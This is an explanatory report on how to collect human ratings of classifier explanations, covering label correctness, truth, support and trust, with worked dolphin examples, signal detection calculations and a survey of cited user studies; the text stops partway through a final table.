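# Human evaluation of machine explanations for classification: rating label correctness, validity, support and trust

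## The four judgements and how they differ

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, film reviews or pairs of sentences, into a fixed set of categories. The category it picks for an input is the predicted label. Many classifiers also give an explanation for the label, such as a sentence, a marked-up picture or a list of features. Researchers often assess how good these explanations are by showing them to people and collecting ratings.

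Evaluators can judge whether the label is correct, whether the explanation is true, whether it supports the label, and whether they would trust the system. People easily confuse these four judgements because a good explanation of a correct label gets a positive answer on all of them. The answers differ when the label or the explanation is flawed. For example, an explanation may be true but irrelevant to the label, or it may argue persuasively for a label that is wrong.

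### Forms of explanation

Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 datasets of textual explanations and treated each explanation as an answer to why an input has its label. One common form is the highlight, which marks the parts of the input that account for the label. If a review calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and the label is "negative", those two words may be the whole explanation. For images, the counterpart is a region, like the picture fragments in *Minimalistic Explanations* (2019), a pilot study with twenty participants.

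Free text has no such limits and can include facts that the input lacks. Wiegreffe and Marasović give an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A white race dog runs on a track in the first sentence and around its yard in the second. The explanation for the label "contradiction" is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard."

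An explanation can also consist of named concepts, such as "dorsal fin" or "smooth skin". *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that take both images and text. The models classified pictures and had to produce increasingly formal explanations, from prose to lists of noun phrases to statements in a formal logic. Accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.1% as the required explanations became more formal, so changing the form of an explanation can also change the labels. *SelfExplain* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) took phrases from both the input and the training data, which are the labelled cases a classifier learns from. For one review that complained of an incomprehensible story, the phrases from the training data were "empty theatres" and "tumble weed".

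Some explanations show similar examples for comparison. In *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), participants saw a handwritten digit, the classifier's label for it, and other digits that people had labelled. *Human-Centered Evaluation of Explanations* (Boyd-Graber, Carton and colleagues, 2022) also covers counterfactuals, which show a changed input that would have received another label. It notes that designers also choose the colours and decide whether an explanation appears with every prediction or only on request.

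The form of an explanation affects how easily the four questions apply. Tan (2022), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, argues that highlighted evidence alone does not explain, because it leaves out how the evidence leads to the label. A highlight is also neither true nor false, so someone has to turn it into a sentence before anyone can rate its truth. For a highlighted fin, that sentence might be "the picture shows a fin", which a rater can check by looking, or "the fin led the classifier to its label", which a rater cannot check by looking because it concerns the classifier's inner workings. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, read heat-maps (highlights in graded colour) as claims about those inner workings.

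### What each judgement is about

Suppose a classifier must label a photograph of a bottlenose dolphin "mammal" or "fish". The photograph, the predicted label and the explanation form one item for a rater to judge.

Label correctness is the rater's judgement of whether the predicted label is right for the input. If a dolphin is labelled "mammal" or "fish", the rater judges only whether that label is right, not the explanation. *QED* (2020), a study of question answering, asked 354 raters to mark a system's answer as correct or incorrect and state how confident they were. The judgement can be mistaken, since someone who believes that dolphins are fish will mark "mammal" as an error.

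Validity is whether the explanation is true, regardless of the label it accompanies. For example, "breathes air through lungs" is true of dolphins whichever label they are given. *ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings of 3,500 explanations for answers to common-sense questions, and its "factual" criterion covers the truth of the stated facts, even if they are irrelevant. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021), raters judged factuality before they saw the question or the label.

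Whether a statement counts as true can depend on whether it is judged against the image or against the class in general. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues score an explanation as "hallucination free" only if every claim in it can be visually verified in the image. The claim that a dolphin has lungs fails that standard because no ordinary photograph shows them, though any zoologist would accept it. An evaluator who wants a judgement about dolphins in general needs to say so.

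Support is whether the explanation, if assumed true, gives a reason for the predicted label. This assumption separates support from validity. For example, "dolphins breathe with gills" is false, but if it were true, it would be a good reason to answer "fish". Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) make the same assumption in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, where the judge treats an inaccurate explanation as true before deciding whether it supports the label. They judged 138 explanations that a version of GPT-3, an older OpenAI language model, had written for natural language inference. Roughly three quarters of the explanations gave a plausible reading of the sentences, and about 80% supported the label. About 60% did both, which is roughly the share expected if the two properties were independent. One author made all the judgements, on a sample of 35 sentence pairs,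 so the figures are rough.

Support also depends on which labels are available. Having lungs is enough to choose "mammal" over "fish", but not if "bird" is also an option, because birds have lungs too. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues score this separately as "local discriminativeness", which rewards features that distinguish the predicted class from the others.

Trust is the rater's stated willingness to rely on the system, for one prediction or in general. It differs from reliance, which is what the rater then does with a prediction, such as accepting or overriding it. In *Play MNIST For Me!* participants rated the correctness of each classification and then filled in an eight-question trust survey at the end, so their trust answers concerned the system as a whole. Rajagopal and colleagues asked about trust item by item, on a scale from 1 to 5. Trust is a separate judgement, but raters draw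 on the other judgements to make it. In *Minimalistic Explanations* the mean trust rating was 3.89 when a picture fragment explained a correct label and 2.17 when it explained an incorrect one.

### The dolphin example

Four explanations, each placed beside each of the two labels, give eight items.

| Predicted label | Explanation | Label correct? | Statement true? | Supports the predicted label? |
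|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal | Breathes air through lungs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mammal | Is intelligent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mammal | Lives in the sea and has fins | Yes | Yes | No, suggests "fish" |
| Mammal | Breathes with gills | Yes | No | No, suggests "fish" |
| Fish | Breathes air through lungs | No | Yes | No, suggests "mammal" |
| Fish | Is intelligent | No | Yes | No |
| Fish | Lives in the sea and has fins | No | Yes | Yes |
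| Fish | Breathes with gills | No | No | Yes |

The table has no column for trust because a trust rating has no correct answer. Two sensible people could look at the same row and differ in how far they would rely on the classifier, depending on what they need it for and what else they have seen it do.

Labelling a dolphin "fish" because it "lives in the sea and has fins" is the awkward case for an evaluator. The explanation is true and is a fair reason for the label, but the label is wrong. A rater who does not know how zoologists classify dolphins will see nothing suspicious in it. With "mammal" and "breathes with gills", the label is right, but the explanation is false and would count against the label if it were true. A single overall score might put both items somewhere in the middle and hide the difference between them.

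The eight rows cover six of the eight possible patterns of yes and no. The other two require a false statement that favours "mammal", such as "has thick fur". Pairing it with each label in turn would produce both patterns.

A plain "no" in the last column also covers two different cases. Intelligence is evidence for neither label (some raters may think it weakly suggests "mammal", but this example treats it as neutral), while having fins is evidence for the label that the classifier rejected. *WT5?!* (2020) used the simple version of the question, in which raters see the input, the predicted label and the explanation and say whether the explanation supports the label. Brassard and colleagues asked raters which answer the explanation justifies, with "none" as an option. Their version would separate "is intelligent" from "lives in the sea and has fins" in the dolphin example, where the predicted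 label is "mammal".

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what made the model give its label. Researchers had often treated the two as one. Validity and support both bear on plausibility, since a true statement that favours the label is likely to convince people. None of the four judgements measures faithfulness.

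In the first row of the table, a rater would rightly approve the label, the statement and the link between them. But the classifier's only input was a photograph, which does not show the lungs. It may have answered "mammal" because the dolphins in its training pictures often swam beside boats, and a separate text generator may then have produced the kind of sentence that people write about mammals. In that case, the rater would learn nothing about the boats. The faithful explanation would be "There is a boat in the background", which most raters would reject as a reason for calling anything a mammal.

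Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. People's ratings measure plausibility instead. Measuring how well people perform with the explanations does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Its users would get better at spotting errors, even though the highlights would have no connection with how the system reached its answers. In practice, Jacovi and Goldberg warn, a judge who reads a convincing explanation of a predicted risk of reoffending may take it for the model's actual reasoning.

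Brassard and colleagues are more willing to draw conclusions from support ratings. If an explanation justifies a different answer from the one the model gave, they count it as unfaithful. That seems too quick, since a badly trained classifier could have answered "mammal" because of the fins. The explanation that fails to support the label would then be the faithful one.

### Names in the literature

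Few papers use the four terms as defined here, and several familiar words change meaning from one paper to the next. The use of "sufficiency" is especially inconsistent. In *DuTrust* (2021), a dataset for telling favourable from unfavourable texts, annotators rated sufficiency on a three-point scale from "can not support label" to "can support label", which this report calls support. Wiegreffe and colleagues asked instead whether an explanation contains not enough, enough or too much information to justify the answer. Rajagopal and colleagues measured sufficiency without raters, by training a second classifier on the explanations alone and recording how often it got the label right.

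Wiegreffe and colleagues use "acceptability" to mean an overall judgement of the explanation. Its rank correlation was 0.17 with factuality and 0.22 with support for the label, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means an identical ordering, so neither can substitute for it. Jiang and colleagues reserve "valid" for explanations that are plausible and also support the label, so readers of their paper may misunderstand the word here.

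"Trustworthy" is the term used furthest from its everyday sense. In *Automated Trustworthiness Testing for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2024), three of the authors labelled individual explanations as trustworthy, untrustworthy or undefined, so the word there describes an explanation and doesn't indicate whether anyone would rely on the system. Jacovi and Goldberg found that other papers used it as a synonym for "faithful". The closest term to "support" is "supportiveness" in *Are Hard Examples also Harder to Explain?* (2022), where it means that the explanation answers why the case receives its label.

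| Judgement | Names in the literature |
|---|---|
| Label correctness | "Correctness" in *Play MNIST For Me!*; "correct" or "incorrect" answer in *QED* |
| Validity | "Factuality" in Wiegreffe and colleagues; "factual" in Brassard and colleagues; "hallucination free" in Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues |
| Support | "Supports label" in Wiegreffe and colleagues; "supportiveness" in *Are Hard Examples also Harder to Explain?*; "adequate justification" in Rajagopal and colleagues; "sufficiency" in *DuTrust* |
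| Trust | "Trustability" in Rajagopal and colleagues |
| No single match | "Acceptability" in Wiegreffe and colleagues; "trustworthy" in *Automated Trustworthiness Testing for Machine Learning Classifiers* |

The matches are approximate. For instance, Wiegreffe and colleagues asked about label support only when a rater had already said that the explanation contained new information.

No standard questionnaire covers the four judgements. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (2024) reviewed 73 user studies and found that only 19 shared an evaluation framework with another study in the sample; most research teams had made their own. Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, reviewed 65 user studies, criticised the lack of standardisation and called for properly tested questionnaires. Donoso-Guzmán,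 Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, examined 82 healthcare studies and reported no consensus on a common framework. *Unifying VXAI* (2026) still finds no agreement on protocols or metrics.

Scales exist for related purposes. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) offers one for how well people understand the individual features in a table of data. It also discusses the System Causability Scale (2020), a deliberately brief measure of how well an explanation conveys causes, and Vilone and Longo's 12-item questionnaire on explanation quality (2023). But for label correctness, validity and support, evaluators mostly have to borrow a question from an earlier study or write their own.

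## Asking whether the predicted label is correct

Label correctness is the easiest of the four judgements to score, because the evaluator can often compare the rater's answer with a known label. However, a rater who has just read a fluent explanation may rate the explanation instead of the label. How often this happens depends on the wording and timing of the question.

### Wording and timing

The question should ask only about the label, for example "Is 'mammal' the right label for this photograph?" In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 24 people responses from a large language model (LLM) and asked "Is the LLM's response correct?" Participants had to judge the reasoning and the final answer together, so they had no good way to rate a right answer with a faulty argument. "Reasonable" is a poor substitute for "correct". Participants in *Play MNIST For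 Me!* rated each classification for both correctness and reasonableness, and the reasonableness ratings followed no clear pattern, perhaps because people understood the word differently.

An evaluator can ask whether the predicted label is correct before showing the explanation, afterwards, or both times. Only an answer given beforehand shows the rater's view of the label without the explanation's influence. People tend to stick to their first answer, which makes it harder to measure that influence by asking the same rater twice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs, with help from an AI tool. Some saw the tool's output from the start, while others first recorded a provisional diagnosis. Those who recorded a diagnosis first agreed with the tool less often, whether it was right or wrong,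 and rarely changed their minds. The radiologists were reacting to predictions rather than explanations, but the same reluctance to change an answer would make an explanation look less influential than it is.

According to research reviewed in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people rely too heavily on a prediction when they see it before deciding, while experts who decide first may neglect advice that is more accurate than their own judgment.

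An evaluator can address this problem in three ways. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), participants worked through every case alone and later saw the same cases in random order with AI support, and many didn't notice the repeats. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave each of 19 students eight answers to mathematics problems without a justification and eight different answers with one, so nobody judged the same answer twice. The evaluator can also assign separate groups of raters to the two conditions, which requires more people but leaves none of them with an earlier answer to defend.

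### Yes or no, a scale, or a probability

Raters can answer yes or no quickly, and their answers directly give the two most important figures, which are how many correct labels they accept and how many incorrect ones. Unlike a yes/no answer, a scale from 1 to 5 can show when a rater still rejects a label but less firmly than before, though some raters give 1s and 5s more readily than others.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked for the probability that an answer was correct. Such ratings need no cut-off between "yes" and "no". The evaluator can pair every right answer with every wrong one and calculate how often the right one has the higher rating. This proportion, called the area under the curve (AUC), is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

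Adding a confidence rating to a yes/no question produces a similar scale, from "surely wrong" to "surely right". The wording has to make clear whether raters are reporting confidence in their own answer or in the predicted label. A rater who is certain that a dolphin is not a fish has high confidence in the answer "no" but none in the label "fish".

Default answers also matter. Fogliato and colleagues used a likelihood slider and a yes/no button, which started at 0% and "no". A finding that a radiologist overlooked therefore produced the same data as one the radiologist had ruled out. Blank starting values would have distinguished these cases.

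### What to score the answers against

Scoring is simple when a trusted label exists, but even established datasets contain mistakes. Three of the *QED* researchers checked existing answers to questions about Wikipedia passages and judged that in about 10% of cases the passage contained no valid short answer. Scoring raters against those answers would have penalised them for correctly rejecting the wrong ones.

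Without a trusted label, evaluators often use the majority view of several raters. Fogliato and colleagues counted a finding as present if at least half of 10 to 13 radiologists had independently reported it. Agreement among those radiologists was only 0.44 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The researchers had deliberately picked difficult images, so some of the AI tool's "errors" may have been defensible readings.

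The majority label should come from people who have not seen the prediction or the explanation, although even their majority can be wrong. Suppose an explanation about fins persuades three of five raters that a dolphin is correctly labelled "fish". If the five raters' own majority sets the standard, "fish" counts as correct and the other two raters count as wrong. A more persuasive explanation will then make the classifier look better.

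### Separating sensitivity from acceptance bias

An explanation can raise the share of correct judgements by helping raters tell right labels from wrong ones. It may also just make raters more willing to accept any label, which looks like an improvement when most labels are right. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, measures these two effects separately.

Let H be the share of correct labels that raters accept and F the share of wrong labels that they accept. Then:

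- sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)
- bias = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

The formulas assume that each label gives the rater an impression of how correct it looks, and that the rater accepts the label if this impression exceeds a threshold. The impressions of wrong and right labels form two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong-label curve is centred at 0, the right-label curve at d, and the threshold is k, then z(F) = −k and z(H) = d − k. The sensitivity is z(H) − z(F) = d, the distance between the two centres. The bias is k − d/2, the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the centres. A negative bias means that the rater leans towards accepting.

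Suppose a classifier has labelled 100 photographs of sea animals "mammal" or "fish", and half the labels are wrong. One group of raters sees only the labels, and another also sees explanations.

| | Right labels accepted (H) | Wrong labels accepted (F) | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 35 of 50 (70%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 0.52 − (−0.52) = 1.05 | 0 |
| With explanations | 42 of 50 (84%) | 24 of 50 (48%) | 0.99 − (−0.05) = 1.04 | −0.47 |

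(The sums use unrounded values of z.) With explanations, raters accept more labels, both right and wrong. Their sensitivity hardly changes, but their threshold for accepting a label drops by almost half a standard deviation. Overall accuracy goes from 70% to 68%, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the explanations did almost nothing. If 90% of the labels in the sample were right, and raters accepted right and wrong labels at the same rates as before, the explanations would raise accuracy from 70% to 81%, and the same evaluator would conclude that they clearly helped.

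The sample needs enough wrong labels to estimate F, because a rater who sees only one will have an F of either 0% or 100%. Since z is infinite at both values, a common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of items before calculating each share.

Zhu and colleagues deal with unbalanced samples differently. They sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether raters judge it correctly without a justification. They then measure raters' accuracy with the justification in each group and average the four scores with equal weight. A rater who accepts every answer scores 1 on both groups of right answers and 0 on both groups of wrong ones, for an average of 0.5, the same as guessing.

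Shifts in bias alone do occur. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people decide whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Those who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence to say "yes" than those who worked alone, with a bias 0.19 lower, and adding an explanation to the recommendation made the difference 0.34. Neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the conditions. Participants with more knowledge of the task had higher sensitivity but were no less prone to the shift, so recruiting experts may not remove it. (Here H is the share of themes that people detected when they were really there. The formulas are the same.)

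In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the specifications. Participants followed the advice more when they could see that the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had set the advice to be right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed.

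In the model of advice-taking in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a leaning towards acceptance improves results when the AI is more accurate than people, though a neutral bias works best when the two are about equally accurate. But when people lean this way, an evaluator cannot take a rise in acceptance as a sign that they have understood anything.

### Whether explanations help people spot wrong labels

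The two experiments in *Play MNIST For Me!*, by Ford, Kenny and Keane, used handwritten digits, which nearly anyone can check. Participants, 165 in one experiment and 184 in the other, rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the classifier's label for each digit was correct. Some saw the three most similar digits from the training data as an explanation. For example, a "6" mislabeled as "0" might appear beside three zeros that looked like sixes. The others saw three unrelated digits, so that the screens looked alike.

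The explanations made misread digits seem slightly more correct. Their mean rating was 1.82 with explanations and 1.62 without in the first experiment, and 1.40 against 1.24 in the second. Ratings of correctly read digits hardly differed (4.73 against 4.67 in the first experiment), but these were already near the top of the scale and had little room to rise. The explanations could therefore have made people more accepting of all labels, not only the wrong ones. On average people still firmly rejected the errors, and the effect was small enough that a yes/no question might not have detected it.

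Ford, Kenny and Keane also varied how often the classifier was wrong, from 3% to 60% of the digits in the first experiment and from 4% to 28% in the second. Trust depended on the error rate, but the explanations had no detectable effect on it. In the first experiment, trust dropped sharply between 3% and 30% errors and then levelled off. People who saw more errors also judged each one less harshly. The mean correctness rating of a misread digit was 1.23 when 3% were wrong and 1.99 when 60% were. Ratings of the same error are therefore hard to compare across samples with different error rates.

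Labels for medical images are harder to check. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, showed six radiologists 36 lung nodules, small growths that may be benign or malignant. For 12 nodules, the radiologists saw only the classifier's malignancy score. For another 12, they also saw scores for attributes such as roundness and margin sharpness. For the remaining 12, they saw all of these scores and prototypes, which are example images that illustrate each attribute. Half of the classifier's outputs in each group were wrong. The radiologists assessed malignancy themselves and said how confident they were in the classifier's output.

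When the classifier was right, the radiologists' own assessments improved with more explanation. When it was wrong, attribute scores alone made little difference, but attribute scores with prototypes made the radiologists less accurate. Their confidence in correct outputs was about the same at all three levels of explanation, but their confidence in wrong outputs tended to rise with more explanation. The study had only six participants, so this is only a tendency, and some of it may be due to the cases because each level used different nodules. The radiologists also worked from a single flat image instead of the three-dimensional scans they were used to. Gallée and colleagues suspect that this made the radiologists less sure of themselves and easier to sway.

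*QED* has the most encouraging result and much more data. Its 354 raters made 14,115 judgements of 50 right and 50 wrong answers. Each rater saw the question and a passage with the system's answer marked in it. One group saw nothing else. Another group also saw the sentence containing the answer highlighted. A third group saw the highlighted sentence plus markings that linked phrases in the question to phrases in the passage that meant the same thing. The percentages below come from the study, except the 55%, which follows from that group's other results. The last two columns are calculated from these percentages using the formulas above.

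| What raters saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 90.4% | about 55% | 1.17 | −0.72 |
| Answer and sentence | 92.4% | 52.9% | 1.36 | −0.75 |
| Answer, sentence and linked phrases | 90.6% | 50.3% | 1.31 | −0.66 |

The negative bias is clear in every row. The researchers had told raters that the system was wrong about half the time, yet raters still marked roughly 71% of the answers as correct. Explanations raised sensitivity a little, and highlighting one sentence raised it as much as the full explanation did. These figures pool all raters, which tends to understate sensitivity when people have different thresholds. The study's own statistical model, which allows for differences among raters and questions, gives good evidence that full explanations helped people catch wrong answers and weaker evidence that the single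 sentence did. In that model, full explanations also made people less accurate on right answers, though the raw percentages barely show this. If that loss is real, part of the gain on wrong answers came from raters being more suspicious of answers in general.

The explanations in *QED* were a best case, because the researchers wrote them by hand to imitate an ideal system. They also pointed raters to evidence in a passage that was already on the screen. That may be why they helped where others have not. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the students could work out the mathematics themselves. They judged 83.6% of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one. With 19 people, that difference is too small to mean much, but there is no sign of a benefit.

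Some formats seem to make faults harder to find. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six ways of presenting a language model's reasoning to 50 people, who had to find planted faults in the reasoning itself. Participants preferred layouts with explicit plans or sub-problems, but they found faults more reliably in plain step-by-step text. With the layouts they preferred, they also more often judged sound reasoning to be faulty.

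### When raters cannot check the label

Steyvers and colleagues tested people who mostly lacked the knowledge to judge the answers. The 301 participants saw how three language models, all now old, answered academic multiple-choice questions and trivia questions. They were told not to look anything up for the trivia questions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer and chose the same one as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

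In one experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest responses gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People gave higher probabilities to answers with longer explanations, which is a shift in bias, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, did not improve. The mean AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest responses, both close to guessing.

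Two studies from 2026 examine related questions with newer models. Friedman and colleagues used GPT-5's explanations for 15 critical-thinking problems and found a less simple effect of length. They estimated that people correctly rejected 25% of wrong outputs with short explanations, 54% with medium ones and 31% with long ones. But only seven outputs were wrong, an average of two or three per length, so one conspicuous error could account for much of the difference. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people solve reasoning problems with a model's help. Adding a summary of the model's reasoning raised participants' trust but not their scores, and they overestimated their own performance whether or not they saw any reasoning.

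People in this position can still respond to signs of doubt in the text. Steyvers and colleagues found that raters thought an answer less likely to be correct when its explanation began with "I am not sure". With the usual explanations, raters' AUC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones was about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. The researchers used the ratings they had collected to simulate a system that uses uncertain wording only when the model's internal probability for its answer is low. The simulated ratings separated correct from incorrect answers better, because the wording now reflected the internal probability, which the usual explanations left out.

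When raters cannot check a label, their sensitivity depends on whether the item contains usable signs of error, and their bias shows how readily they are persuaded. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) deliberately recruited such raters and found that one-sided explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. An evaluator who has the correct labels can use such raters to find out whether an explanation misleads. Without the correct labels, the evaluator cannot calculate H and F and can measure only the share of labels that raters accept.

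## Asking whether the explanation is a correct statement

A validity question should let raters call a statement true even when it is irrelevant or is given for a wrong label. For the dolphin photograph, the evaluator could show the sentence "Dolphins breathe with gills" and ask "Is this statement true?", with the answers "true", "false", "cannot tell" and "not a factual claim". The evaluator should hide the predicted label and tell raters whether they may look things up.

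### Hiding the label

Raters who see the label "fish" beside a statement may reject the statement because they reject the label. Wiegreffe and colleagues avoided this by asking about factuality first. Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, likewise told raters to judge first whether the explanation was "a true statement about the real world", and only then to look at the label and the question. But raters also had to flag an example as not applicable if they disagreed with its label, which partly undid this order because they had to read the label to decide. Separate screens would enforce the order better than instructions do.

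Some explanations only state the label, such as "Paper money is not a correct option", one of the common-sense explanations in that study. They contain no separate fact to check, so the right answer is "not a factual claim".

Without the label, the evaluator also has to decide what the statement is about. "Breathes with gills" could describe the predicted class or the animal in the photograph. If the classifier has called a dolphin a fish, "Fish breathe with gills" is true but "This animal breathes with gills" is false. The two readings often give the same answer when the label is right, so the choice matters most when the label is wrong. It is safer to read the statement as describing the animal in the photograph, because the explanation is supposed to account for the label of that input.

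### One claim at a time

The explanation "Lives in the sea and has fins" contains two claims. A rater who accepted only one would have no correct answer, so the evaluator should split the sentence before anyone rates it.

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, automated this step. They split 500 sentences into shorter phrases by hand and trained a language model to split the rest. For example, "The hen is brown and has a white chest" became "brown" and "white chest". They also removed class names, so "leaves of the orange dahlia are long and narrow" became "leaves of the flower are long and narrow". Removing the name hides the label, but it also turns a claim about orange dahlias into a claim about flowers in general.

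Splitting a phrase can lose a claim. One of the system's phrases for a badger was "short legs and long body make it an excellent digger". Splitting it into "short legs", "long body" and "excellent digger" drops the claim that the badger's build makes it dig well. If that link matters, it needs its own statement.

The evaluator then has to combine the answers. Counting an explanation as true only if every claim is true penalises longer explanations. If each claim has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, an explanation with one claim passes 90% of the time and one with five claims passes 59% of the time. Scoring the share of true claims can reward length instead, because a system can raise its score by adding trivial truths, such as "dolphins have tails". Reporting both figures lets readers see either distortion.

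### When neither "true" nor "false" fits

"Cannot tell" is for a claim the rater understands but cannot check, while "Not a factual claim" is for text with nothing to check. Brassard and colleagues offered "yes", "no" and "N/A". Their raters chose "N/A" for "I desire to look good", which was supposed to explain why a shirt no longer had a hole. Without a "cannot tell" option, a rater who doesn't know whether dolphins have gills has to guess or misuse "N/A".

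Averages should exclude "N/A" answers. Brassard and colleagues coded "yes" as 1, "no" as 0 and "N/A" as −1 when they calculated mean factuality, so an explanation that stated no facts lowered the mean more than a false one did. In their data, the majority answer was "yes" for 84% of explanations, "no" for 4% and "N/A" for 10%. About 95% of the explanations that made a factual claim were rated true, but the reported mean was only 0.75.

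### Truth about the world and truth about the picture

Raters need knowledge or a reference book to check a claim about the world, such as "dolphins have lungs", but they must look at the picture to check a claim about it, such as "the photo shows a fin". A bottlenose dolphin has a dorsal fin, for example, but a photograph of only its head does not show it, so the claim about the world is true and the claim about the picture is false.

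Raters in *Language in a Bottle* judged the same kind of phrase, a short description of a class, in two ways. GPT-3 wrote sentences about each class, which the researchers turned into phrases before selecting a set for each class. CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, then scored every phrase against the input image. The classifier weighted these scores to choose a label, and the phrases with the largest weights served as its explanation of the class.

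Yang and colleagues evaluated the five top phrases for each of 20 classes in each of 11 image datasets. Raters saw a phrase with 12 images and had to select those "that you could describe a part or aspect of using the phrase". This one question produced both scores, and only the images differed:

- For factuality, ten images came from the class that the phrase was supposed to describe. The score is the share of the ten that raters selected.
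- For groundability, the ten images were those that CLIP had matched most strongly with the phrase, whatever their class. The score is again the share selected.

The flower dataset was too small for ten images per class, so its factuality score used eight. Two other images were controls, drawn at random from other classes. Raters could also mark a phrase as non-visual, nonsensical or containing unknown vocabulary. Three raters judged each phrase, from a pool of 477.

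The table compares the full system with a version that picked its phrases at random and a version that started from random weights instead of GPT-3's associations between phrases and classes.

| Version | Factuality | Groundability | Non-visual phrases | Nonsensical phrases | Phrases with unknown vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 24.0% | 14.1% | 4.8% | 8.0% | 10.2% |
| Random phrases | 22.8% | 22.5% | 5.6% | 9.6% | 10.5% |
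| Random starting weights | 14.1% | 20.2% | 5.8% | 8.7% | 10.7% |

The full system had the highest factuality and the lowest groundability, so a single score for "correct" phrases would have hidden this trade-off. Yang and colleagues suggest that their selection method favours specific phrases, which are harder for CLIP to match with images.

A factuality of 24% means that raters matched the average phrase with about a quarter of the pictures of its class, not that 24% of the phrases were true. For example, the phrase "breeds in greenland, iceland, and northern russia" is true of the Arctic tern, and "large bed in the back for carrying cargo" is false of the horse, but a rater who judged only by the pictures would select nothing for either, because neither phrase fits any photograph of the animal. Factuality was 37.8% for pictures of human actions but 11.5% for flowers, and the researchers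 note that much of what GPT-3 wrote about flowers was not visual. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, phrases from Wikipedia and from the dictionary-like database WordNet scored lower than GPT-3's, probably because definitions often describe things that photographs don't show, rather than because the reference works contain errors.

Groundability measures whether people and CLIP apply a phrase to the same pictures. If CLIP's top ten images for "dorsal fin" were all sharks with visible fins, groundability would be 100%, but the result would give no information about dolphins. If they were pictures of boats, the phrase would be a misleading name for whatever CLIP had detected. Neither score can establish that dolphins have lungs. To check that, the evaluator has to ask about dolphins without showing photographs.

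The quality checks have weaknesses too. Pairs of raters agreed 69.83% of the time, but this figure is not corrected for chance. Two people who each ticked 24% of the images at random would agree on about 64% of them, so if the researchers counted agreement image by image, the raters' agreement was only slightly better than chance. The researchers also discarded any response that selected a control image, unless all the raters of that phrase had done so, which removed 18% of responses. This rule catches careless raters, but it can also discard correct answers, because a phrase like "brown" can fit a picture from another class. Raters also marked "small and black" as non-visual in a dataset of tiny, blurred images. They probably meant that they could not see well enough to judge, and a "cannot tell" option would have let them say so.

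### Questions that mix truth with relevance

For ACORN, Brassard and colleagues asked "Stated facts are generally true?" They assessed relevance separately, by asking whether the explanation is related to the question and whether it contains unnecessary information. The word "generally" helps with statements like "Mammals give birth to live young", which a pedantic rater could reject because of the platypus.

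Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, asked instead whether an explanation was misleading. Their instructions define a misleading explanation as one containing elements that are "wrong or irrelevant", such as one that argues for a wrong label.

| Predicted label | Explanation | Are the stated facts true? | Is the explanation misleading? |
|---|---|---|---|
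| Mammal | Breathes air through lungs | Yes | No |
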